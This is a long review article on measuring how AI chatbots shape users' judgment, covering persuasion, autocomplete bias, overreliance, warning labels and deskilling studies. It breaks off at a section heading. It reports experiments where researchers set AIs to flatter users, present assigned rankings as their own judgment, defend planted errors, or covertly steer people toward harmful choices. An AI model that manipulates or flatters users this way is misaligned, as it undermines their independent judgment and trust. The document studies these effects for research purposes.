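None of the experiments above included a sham feature. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the people who saw arguments for both answers had more to read than the others. They were also told that at least one of the arguments must contain a problem, such as bad logic or an invented fact. That warning alone might have made them move less towards the AI's answer. To test this, researchers could give another group an equally pointed warning and an equally long text that doesn't argue for either answer.

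Two opposed advisers provide more text than one, as well as a second side, so a fairer comparison would let a single adviser write as much as the two together.

### The same comparisons for moral arguments

Researchers can make all these comparisons if they ask people whether moral arguments are valid. They can't make them all with Nadia's question, because nobody can calculate what users would score by always accepting the chatbot's conclusion. In the validity study, everyone would read the same arguments, half of them with a planted flaw. Some people would judge the arguments alone, and others could ask a chatbot that is right about some arguments and wrong about others. The chatbot would have the safeguard, a sham feature or neither. Someone who always accepted the chatbot's answer would get the same score as the chatbot.

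Participants should also be able to answer that they can't tell. Otherwise, a safeguard that leads people to withhold judgment on an argument they don't understand would get no credit for it.

Nobody knows how often chatbots misjudge the moral arguments people bring to them in daily life, so the researchers can't choose one realistic error rate for the trial. They can, however, report the error rate above which the safeguard helps.

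## Can users tell how much an AI has influenced them?

Comparing randomly assigned groups takes hundreds of participants, so many evaluations of AI interfaces ask users whether they felt in control. Nadia could answer in seconds, but to answer correctly she would need to know what she would now think about eating meat if she had never opened the chatbot, and she has no memory of that.

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the classic paper on whether people can tell what influenced their judgments. In one experiment, they asked shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their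 judgments with a plausible theory of what usually causes them, so their explanations are right only when the theory is right. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as their main reason for wanting an AI's help with an email, but urgency did not predict when they wanted it.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, someone who thinks of herself as independent will report that a chatbot had little influence on her, however much it changed her views.

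### Measuring influence without asking

Researchers can measure influence with a control group, with randomly assigned AI positions, or with both. Suppose people end up at 58 on Nadia's scale after talking to a chatbot that argues against eating meat, at 42 after talking to one that defends it, and at 52 in a control group. The two chatbots moved people 16 points apart, or 8 points each on average. With the control group, researchers can also see that the defense of eating meat had more influence, moving people 10 points while the argument against it moved them 6.

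*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment that used both methods. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some with an AI writing assistant biased towards one side and some without AI. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with an AI assigned a stance shifted people's opinions even when its instructions didn't mention persuasion.

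Group averages can't prove that any one person misjudged the chatbot's influence, but they can be used to test whether people judge it correctly on average. Researchers could ask everyone who used the chatbot what rating they would have given without it. If people are right on average, the mean of these guesses should match the control group's mean rating. The studies below asked less precise questions, so their results are harder to interpret.

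### Autocomplete that changed attitudes

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people that Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others could press the tab key to accept suggestions they saw from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

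People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. The suggestions also had more effect than the list of the AI's arguments, so the content of the arguments probably doesn't explain the whole shift, although people may have read the list less carefully. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

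The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who received AI suggestions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

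Some of them may have been right. If 60% of people had not moved at all, an average shift of half a point would require the others to move by 1.25 points on average, which is possible on a five-point scale. Calling the suggestions balanced is also weak evidence that people failed to notice the influence, because people convinced by good arguments would probably say the same.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Yet in Orchinik and Rand's experiment, a short warning nearly halved the effect of an AI that argued openly. Perhaps people who have been warned can discount an open argument more easily than a sentence they have just put into their own essay. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. She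 mentions the possibility that people infer their attitudes from what they have written. In that case, they would sincerely report that the view was their own.

### Which source changed their minds?

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured influence within each person. The study showed 278 Americans four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants first saw the product's Amazon description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other, in an order randomly assigned to each participant. At each of the three stages, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The study measured a source's influence as the change in a rating after the source appeared, counted as positive if the rating moved in the source's direction.

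Participants then ranked the sources by how helpful they had been. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, though Wang and colleagues report that the summary influenced them more in about 27 to 28%. They made the opposite mistake, ranking the summary higher when the reviews had influenced them more, in only about 5% of cases.

The published percentages are not quite consistent. The researchers also report that people overlooked the summary's larger influence in about 28% of cases. Since people sometimes did recognize it, the summary must have had the larger influence in more than 28% of cases, and the other figures imply about 39%. Either way, people underestimated the summary's influence.

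People's rankings matched the measured influence in about 67% of cases, but someone who always named the reviews would have been right in roughly 61% to 72%, depending on which of the figures is correct. The correlation between how highly people ranked a source and how far it had moved them is better evidence of insight. It was about 0.23 for AI summaries and 0.22 for reviews, so people had a modest idea of what had influenced them. The researchers had not planned any of these comparisons.

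Part of the gap can also be explained without assuming that people misjudged what influenced them. A source can be helpful without changing anyone's rating, for example by confirming what another source said. Suppose a negative summary lowers someone's rating of the camera from 4 to 2, and four negative reviews then leave it at 2. By this measure, the summary had all the influence, even if the reviews alone would have had the same effect. This person could reasonably call the reviews more helpful because they described customers' own experiences. Asking "which of these changed your rating more?" would have been a fairer test.

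### Trusting the AI less without being influenced less

Many evaluations ask users what they think of the AI instead of how it affected them. A safeguard can change users' opinions without changing the AI's effect on them.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Its instructions told it to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label, while others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Merely labelling it as AI had no detectable effect on any measure. The table shows the effects of the other two labels in standard deviations, compared with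 no label:

| | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral trust in the AI | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity of the AI | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The first three effects are statistically significant and the last two are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer a false sense of protection. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the labels lowered people's belief that they were in the right almost as much as they lowered the AI's perceived objectivity. The researchers had decided in advance to conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if the 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For the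 belief that one was in the right, the intervals for these two labels extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so the labels may have had a small benefit. Everyone talked to the same flattering AI, so the experiment can't show how much influence there was for the labels to remove. It does show that a drop in trust is poor evidence that a warning protects people's judgment.

Influence can also grow while opinions of the AI stay the same. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with experience of the stock market to rank three drug companies as investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and there was no correct order. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of what the participant thought, and told it to present that ranking as its own judgment.

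For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their job, household, values and other personal details, while the evidence about the companies stayed the same. It might tell someone "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Personalization made people more likely to change their ranking (59% did, compared with 35% without it) and moved rankings closer to the AI's. It had no detectable effect on how people rated the AI's correctness, intelligence, likeability, response quality, reliability or morality, or on their willingness to use it again. A separate analysis ruled out changes of more than 0.4 standard deviations in all of these except likeability.

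People also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, but those ratings moved towards the AI's favorite by about the same amount with and without personalization.

Users' ratings of how persuasive an AI was can be a misleading measure of how much it influenced them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), people rated an AI that shared their opinion as more persuasive than one that opposed it, but changed their opinion more after talking to the opposing one. They may have taken "persuasive" to mean that the AI argued well, and people who already agree with an AI have little room to move closer to its opinion.

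### When people do notice

Rahman and colleagues also asked participants how much the AI had influenced their decision. Personalization raised the average answer from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale. Participants also noticed that the AI was using information about them. So they had some sense of the extra influence, but this awareness didn't stop them from changing their rankings.

This seems to conflict with the autocomplete experiments, where most people denied any influence. One likely reason is that the investors could see whether they had changed their minds, because their first ranking was on the screen during the conversation and they ranked the companies again a few minutes later. Anyone who had switched to the AI's order could infer that it had influenced them, without any insight into their own thinking. The essay writers had either given no earlier opinion or given one weeks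 before.

If this explanation is right, AI interfaces might make influence easier to notice by asking users for a rating before the conversation and showing it to them afterwards. Researchers could test this by collecting a rating from everyone beforehand and showing it afterwards to only a random half of them. That half should then be better at estimating how much their views had changed.

Some people also notice that an AI is steering them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss invented financial or emotional problems with either a neutral AI or one of two manipulative versions that secretly steered them towards a harmful choice. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option about 42% of the time with the manipulative versions and 13% of the time with the neutral one. Between 76% and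 87% of people still called the manipulative versions helpful. But in the financial scenarios, 13% of the people who talked to one manipulative version and 29% of those who talked to the other mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Nobody who talked to the neutral AI did. The researchers had not asked about motives, so more people may have been suspicious than said so.

People can also notice a change but underestimate its size. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that participants noticed a chatbot's opinions moving towards their own, but thought the shift was much smaller than the researchers measured.

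### What reported effort shows

The best-known evidence that AI reduces critical thinking at work comes from a survey by Lee and colleagues, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). They collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers and asked whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took. People who were more confident in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more.

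The survey is good evidence about how people experience working with AI. It can't show that AI made them think less, because it had no comparison group working without AI, and people may trust an AI most on easy tasks that need little thought anyway. It also can't show whether their work got worse. The reports of effort could be wrong too, since fluent text might make a task feel easier than it was. People can find it just as hard to judge their own skill, and those who use AI can feel they are improving while getting worse.

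People are also poor at predicting how much they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use it on 33% of simple tasks but used it on 47%. The researchers found no evidence that it saved them time or effort. To check people's reports of effort, researchers need to time them or record what they do, with and without AI.

### What only users can say

If Nadia moved from 30 to 70 because the argument convinced her, she may be glad the chatbot changed her mind. Measuring how far she moved won't show whether she endorses the change, so researchers have to ask her, preferably after showing her what happened.

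In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 Americans to guess how they used AI for personal questions, then analyzed their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages. The researchers separated requests for a judgment or decision, such as "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?", from requests for help in reaching one. Only 12 participants correctly named their most frequent kind of use. Participants tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking and underestimate how often they asked the AI to judge or decide.

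After seeing the results, 92% agreed that the report was accurate. Twenty-five said their overall use of AI was about right, 23 said it was more than they wanted and four said it was less. Nineteen planned to ask AI for fewer judgments and decisions. One person felt "a little gross" about having asked the AI what to do so often. Chat histories alone could not have shown which users minded how they used AI. The study did not check whether anyone changed their habits, and it measured what people asked for rather than how the answers influenced them.

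Immediate approval is a poor substitute for this kind of reflection. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude for signs that users might be handing over value judgments or personal decisions, or forming distorted beliefs. Users gave conversations with these signs a thumbs-up more often than average, but ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on the AI's judgments or scripts. Some who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

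Researchers also need to ask users how they feel about a safeguard, because people may turn off one that they find patronizing or tiring. But a safeguard that people like isn't necessarily effective. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which users gave the worst ratings to the interfaces that reduced overreliance the most.

Asking people whether they endorse their new attitudes could also help explain why the autocomplete users kept theirs after learning that the suggestions were biased. They may have found good reasons for those attitudes while writing, or they may have assumed that the bias had affected only other people. Researchers could show each person their earlier rating and the average shift among people who used the tool, then ask whether they stand by their new view and why. People who give a reason that still seems good to them may be endorsing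 the change. Those who deny being influenced, even though their rating moved, have not yet considered whether to endorse the change.

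## What do records of how people work reveal?

A process trace is a record of what a user does while reasoning. If a user discusses with a chatbot whether eating meat is wrong, the trace could show whether they asked about one of the chatbot's premises or looked up a claim about farming. Researchers could use this evidence even though they have no answer key for the moral question and users are bad at reporting what influenced them. If some traces go with good judgment on arguments that researchers know to be sound or flawed, similar traces might also be evidence of good judgment on moral questions.

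The same trace can usually mean more than one thing:

| Trace | Usual reading | Rival reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An answer written before seeing the AI's | The user had her own view | She typed a placeholder to get to the AI's answer |
| A long time on the page | Careful thought | Confusion or distraction |
| Opening a source | Checking a claim | Glancing at it, or taking a working link as proof |
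| Questions and objections to the AI | Testing the argument | Seeking reassurance |
| Editing the AI's text | Correcting it | Changing the style |
| Thinking aloud | The user's actual reasoning | A tidied account for the listener |
| Looking at a sentence repeatedly | Weighing it | Struggling to read it |
| Brain activity | Mental effort | A different task or strategy |

Recording people's answers before they see the AI's makes the other records easier to interpret. Without that first answer, someone who was right all along looks the same as someone who adopted the AI's answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams gave up a right first answer for the AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on the wrong answer. However, writing down an answer may commit people to it, so asking for one can change how they respond to the AI.

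### Does opening a source go with better judgment?

To validate a trace, researchers need to show that people who leave it reject more unsound arguments and accept more sound ones. A trace that is associated only with rejecting more arguments may just identify suspicious users.

No study has done this for moral arguments, but Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, report suitable data for factual questions. They asked 308 adults in the United States eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI gave the wrong answer to half of them. Four of its eight responses came with links to sources. The d' values here are calculated from the published rates:

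| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened a source | 82% | 63% | 0.57 |
| Opened no source | 75% | 76% | −0.03 |

People who opened no source followed the AI's wrong answers as often as its right ones. Those who opened a source followed right answers more often and wrong answers less often, so opening a source is a useful sign of independent judgment. However, they still followed most of the wrong answers.

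The clicks may not have caused the improvement. Participants chose whether to click, and 189 of them never did, so the others may have been more careful in general. To find out, researchers could require a random half of participants to open a source. If that didn't help, voluntary clicks could still be a sign of a careful user, but a safeguard that got everyone to click would increase clicks without improving users' judgment.

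The links in this experiment also mostly led to accurate pages. Checking can backfire if it turns up misleading information, or if people look only for supporting evidence, as may have happened when online research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

Another limitation is that most people leave no such trace. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system it tested. The number of checks can also change without any clear benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to difficult medical questions. Showing how uncertain the AI was about each step of its reasoning led people to search the web less and open fewer links, while showing its uncertainty about each word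 made them agree with it more. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were too hard.

### Logs of people working with planted errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to record the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people. Participants ranked items for survival on the moon and in the desert, summarized a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had told the AI to include plausible errors and defend them. One such error was the claim that matches were crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited there.

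A program grouped similar 10-to-60-second stretches of activity, and the researchers compared these groups with how much the errors had affected participants' work. In the travel task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept few errors copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before starting.

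The result for copying partly follows from the scoring, since anyone who pastes a paragraph with a wrong ticket price puts that error in their itinerary. In the summary and travel tasks, someone who ignored the AI entirely would also have got a perfect score. So the study can't show whether people with better habits kept the AI's good suggestions. A trace would have to predict that to be a valid measure of discernment.

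In the survival task, a long pause followed by typing and deleting a message to the AI appeared only among people who relied on it heavily, the opposite of what many evaluators would expect. Some of these people had noticed a real problem. One message read, "But there is no air on the moon?" But they took their doubts to the same AI that had made the error, and one participant reported that "it convinced me". This pattern comes from only nine people. Some of the patterns may also be due to chance, because the program found 154 groups of activity, of which 18 passed the researchers' checks and were associated with high or low overreliance. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict overreliance from behavior.

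A smaller study by Kim and colleagues also suggests that questioning an AI often doesn't help. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT's help, then tried again using suggested challenges such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. So an objection may be better evidence that someone noticed a problem than that they resolved it.

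A request for changes doesn't always mean that someone noticed a problem. *Is That Clear?* (2026) coded why participants asked the AI to revise its answers, because some requests reflected personal preference rather than a mistake in the answer.

### Time and eye movements

In the experiment with source links, people spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a source. But better tools can make careful checking faster. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people check AI-generated answers against a document. People who were shown relevant passages worked faster than those who read the full document, with comparable quality. People who were shown an AI's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate, so time alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

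Eye-tracking gives more detail but is just as hard to interpret. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) includes a record of someone reading about superdeterminism, an idea in physics. The reader looked at the heading and opening sentence six times, returned to earlier terms after a first pass, and twice glanced at the edge of the monitor. The reader may have been testing a difficult claim or may have been lost.

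Layout also affects how people read. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), people who saw two AI responses side by side read the left one faster, and focused on different parts of a response depending on its position. A safeguard that shows both sides of an argument could therefore change where people look without changing how they think. It isn't clear that any measure of eye movements predicts whether people will reject bad AI advice.

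### Accepted, verified or doubted

Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, recorded how people handled claims about a question with no established correct answer. Fifteen people thought aloud while preparing for a simulated town hall meeting about a proposed data center. They spent eight minutes with each of three tools: a map with documents, the same materials with a chatbot, and a system called EJAI. EJAI added notes about missing evidence, along with two AI characters, an environmental advocate and a corporate executive, who argued with each other.

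The researchers' coding scheme included three ways of responding to a claim:

- accepted: the person adopts the claim without checking it;
- verified: the person checks the claim, whether or not it holds up;
- doubted but unverified: the person expresses skepticism but doesn't check.

The third category is useful because doubt without checking may be mere suspicion. Blanchard and colleagues likewise treat skepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes in their review. The table shows how often each code appeared:

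| | Map | Map and chatbot | EJAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| Verified | 5 | 12 | 21 |
| Doubted but unverified | 8 | 4 | 8 |

People seem to have checked more with EJAI, but Pačes-Wiles and colleagues say that the code counts "are not findings". They used the codes to find relevant passages in the transcripts. GPT-5.4 assigned the codes first, one researcher reviewed all of them, and two others independently coded 10% of the material. The team compared the results to refine the codes but reports no agreement figure, so we don't know whether other coders would get similar counts.

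EJAI may also have given people more to doubt. In a separate test, 7 of the 77 factual claims that the corporate executive character made on its own had no support in the system's evidence. People can also check claims poorly. One participant took agreement between the two characters as a sign that a claim was credible, although both used the same model and evidence.

The scheme would need some changes to cover moral arguments. Nadia can look up how farms treat pigs, but not whether taste justifies causing pain. She could test that premise by thinking of a counterexample, so coders would have to count that as verification.

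Thinking aloud can also interfere with the reasoning it is meant to reveal. When Liu and colleagues tried it in pilot tests, unsupervised participants stopped talking, while supervised ones found the task more mentally demanding.

### How much of the writing came from the AI?

Researchers can also compare what a user writes with what the AI wrote. The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of different words in both texts / number of different words in either text

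Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people read a short story and complete two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They also scored the unaided texts against the suggestion that other participants had seen. This baseline matters because people writing about the same story will use many of the same words anyway. Average similarity was as follows:

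| | Without suggestion | With suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

The increase in similarity of meaning could easily be due to chance, and the increase in shared words was only borderline significant. The effects were clearer in the task where the AI gave a full answer than in the one where it gave an outline. But one task was analytical and the other creative, so the type of task could explain the difference.

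Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and distinguish it from overreliance. All the suggestions were accurate, so the study can't show whether people would have left out bad ones. Similar wording is also weak evidence of agreement. "Taste does not justify pain" has a similarity of 0.8 to its opposite, "taste does justify pain", but 0 to its paraphrase, "flavor can't excuse suffering". Measures of meaning are designed to catch such paraphrases, but they can't show whether a writer weighed an idea before adopting it.

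The researchers then let four students see their similarity scores as they wrote. One tried to lower the scores, and another decided there was room to rely on the AI more. Users who can see a record of how they work may change the record without changing how they reason.

### Brain recordings of essay writers

In the best-known study of this kind, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 54 people from universities around Boston to three groups of only 18, which wrote essays with GPT-4o, a search engine or no tools. Participants wrote one essay in each of three sessions and had 20 minutes per essay. The topics included whether loyalty requires unconditional support and whether more fortunate people have a greater moral obligation to help others.

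Participants wore a headset with 32 electrodes that recorded their brains' electrical activity. The researchers estimated connectivity, roughly how well activity at one electrode predicts activity at another, and report that it was strongest in people without tools and weakest in those using AI. After the first session, 15 of the 18 AI users struggled to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

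Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which former AI users wrote without tools and people who had written without tools used AI. The former AI users showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign of under-engagement. But everyone wrote on a topic they had already written about, and nobody kept the same tool, so familiarity with the topic may have affected the results.

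In a comment on *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The original team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how it corrected for false positives. It also counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of these connections didn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In one frequency band, the AI group seems to have had more of them than the group without tools. On the study's website, the team asks readers to treat its conclusions as preliminary.

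The difference in quoting is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with 18 people per group. But people find it harder to quote sentences they didn't write, and Stanković and colleagues point out that understanding matters more than reciting. The researchers also asked participants to summarize their arguments, which would have been more relevant to independent judgment, but Stanković and colleagues found no results for that question.

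Lower connectivity is also weak evidence that people stopped judging for themselves, because it could reflect differences in attention, strategy or motivation. Reading and choosing text differs from composing it, so someone who carefully assessed every argument from the AI might still show less of the brain activity involved in writing.

### Two users with the same answer

Suppose Nadia and Tom both rate "eating meat is wrong" at 30, read the same argument from a chatbot and end at 70. They leave these records:

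| | Nadia | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reading | Writes that taste might be a good enough reason | Writes "not sure" |
| Time | 4 minutes | 6 minutes, including a long pause |
| Sources | Opens none | Opens two for three seconds each |
| Question to the chatbot | Asks whether the argument covers animals that live well and die painlessly | Asks whether it is sure |
| Summary | "Taste wouldn't excuse hurting a dog, so why a pig?" | Pastes the chatbot's last paragraph |

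Nadia's question identifies a case where a premise might fail, and her summary applies the reason to another animal. It would be hard to do either without following the argument. Tom looks more careful when judged by time and clicks, but he may have deferred. He may also have thought the argument through during the pause and pasted a paragraph that expressed his conclusion well. Like Howell's Ursula, he could be good at judging and bad at explaining.

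An evaluator needs a validation study to estimate how much a question like Nadia's indicates about a user's judgment. Suppose such a study found that 60% of people who could tell valid arguments from flawed ones asked questions like hers, compared with 20% of those who couldn't. If the evaluator initially gave each user a 50% chance of being able to tell, Nadia's question should raise hers to 75%, and the lack of one should lower Tom's to about 33%. Her summary may add less evidence than it seems to, because skill with words could produce both the question and the summary. The evaluator could learn more by asking Nadia and Tom whether the argument also applies to leather, and why.

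These numbers would no longer hold if the company added a safeguard instructing every user to question a premise. Tom might then type a question like Nadia's just to follow the instruction. The researchers would have to repeat the validation study with people using the safeguard.

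## Do people still reason well after the AI is taken away?

A month after her conversation with a chatbot about meat, Nadia hears a friend make an argument about leather at dinner, and she has no chatbot to ask. She may judge the argument better than she would have before if the chatbot taught her how to examine such arguments, but worse if it examined them for her all month, even if her answers were good while she had its help.

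Researchers can find out by testing people without the AI. The test items must be new, because people can remember the verdict on an argument they have already discussed. A stronger test is also given days or weeks later, when people have forgotten some of what they learned and are no longer tired from the session. For example, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay, with or without AI, then tested them without it immediately and again a week later.

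The most demanding tests look for transfer, which means applying a skill to a different kind of problem. Someone who has learned to spot the shift in "right" in the yacht argument might be tested on this one:

> Every law has a lawmaker. Nature has laws. So nature has a lawmaker.

The argument is about a new subject but has the same flaw, because it uses "law" to mean first a rule that somebody lays down and then a regularity in nature. A harder test would use a different flaw or have people write their own argument.

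### What a lower score can mean

People who do badly on an unaided test after using AI may have lost a skill. They may also have failed to gain one that they would have gained by practicing alone, or they may just be less willing to try. A test at the start and a control group that practices without AI help to separate these explanations, as in this invented example:

| | Score at the start | Score after using AI | Score after practicing alone |
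| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill lost | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Skill never gained | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Harder final test | 60% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the AI did no harm. But without the control group, that result would look exactly like a lost skill.

People in the AI group may score lower because they are unwilling to try. Researchers can check for this by counting skipped questions or by paying some people for correct answers. If payment closes the gap with the control group, people still had the skill.

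### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans for three randomized experiments that each ended with an unaided test (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

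The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. People with AI did better than the control group while they had it. These are the results for the three unaided questions at the end:

| | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
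| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences between the groups are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment had a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues point out themselves. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying from the AI. Exclusions, including those for failed attention checks, removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If everyone excluded had stayed in and solved none of the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%, so the flaw could account for the whole reported gap.

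In the second experiment, everyone first solved three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants (12% and 13%). The control group also got a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the other group lost the AI. With these changes, the gap in solved problems shrank from 16 points in the first experiment to 6 points, which is probably the best estimate for fractions.

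Skipping explains only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped. The AI group had also practiced less, and some people may have typed a careless answer instead of pressing "skip". Adults are unlikely to lose their ability to do fractions in ten minutes, so lost skill seems the least plausible explanation.

Liu and colleagues suggest that after a few instant answers, working alone feels slower and harder than before, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Disappointment may also have played a part, since the AI group lost a sidebar that solved everything, while the control group lost one it had little use for. The test had only three questions and came immediately after the sidebar was removed, so it can't show whether the effect outlasts any disappointment.

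### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it:

| Use of AI | Share of the AI group | Solved unaided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

The control group, which never had AI, solved 77%, about the same as people who asked for hints. People who asked for answers also skipped more problems than either group.

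People chose how to use the AI, so we can't conclude from these results that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. In the last row, people who ignored the AI did 12 points better than the control group, although both had worked through the same problems without help. Those who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The groups had similar scores on the three problems at the start, but those were too easy to measure either quality well. Some of the people who asked for answers would presumably have done worse anyway.

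A fairer comparison randomly assigns people to an AI that gives answers or one that gives hints. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. It took four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practiced with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

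| | Practice, compared with control | Exam without AI, compared with control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | about the same |

This is some of the best evidence that a safeguard can protect a skill, because the safeguard was randomly assigned and the students were learning real school material. It doesn't show whether the hints or the teachers' input was responsible. Students with GPT Tutor also learned no more than those with a textbook, though their practice scores were more than twice as high. Judging the tutor by those scores would have greatly overstated how much it helped students learn.

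Liu and colleagues are less hopeful about AIs that ask questions instead of answering them. They think this design may help "at the margins" but still leaves users tempted to hand over the work. A student at home who wants the answer can open another chatbot. Schools can avoid this problem more easily than companies can.

### Heavy users and light users

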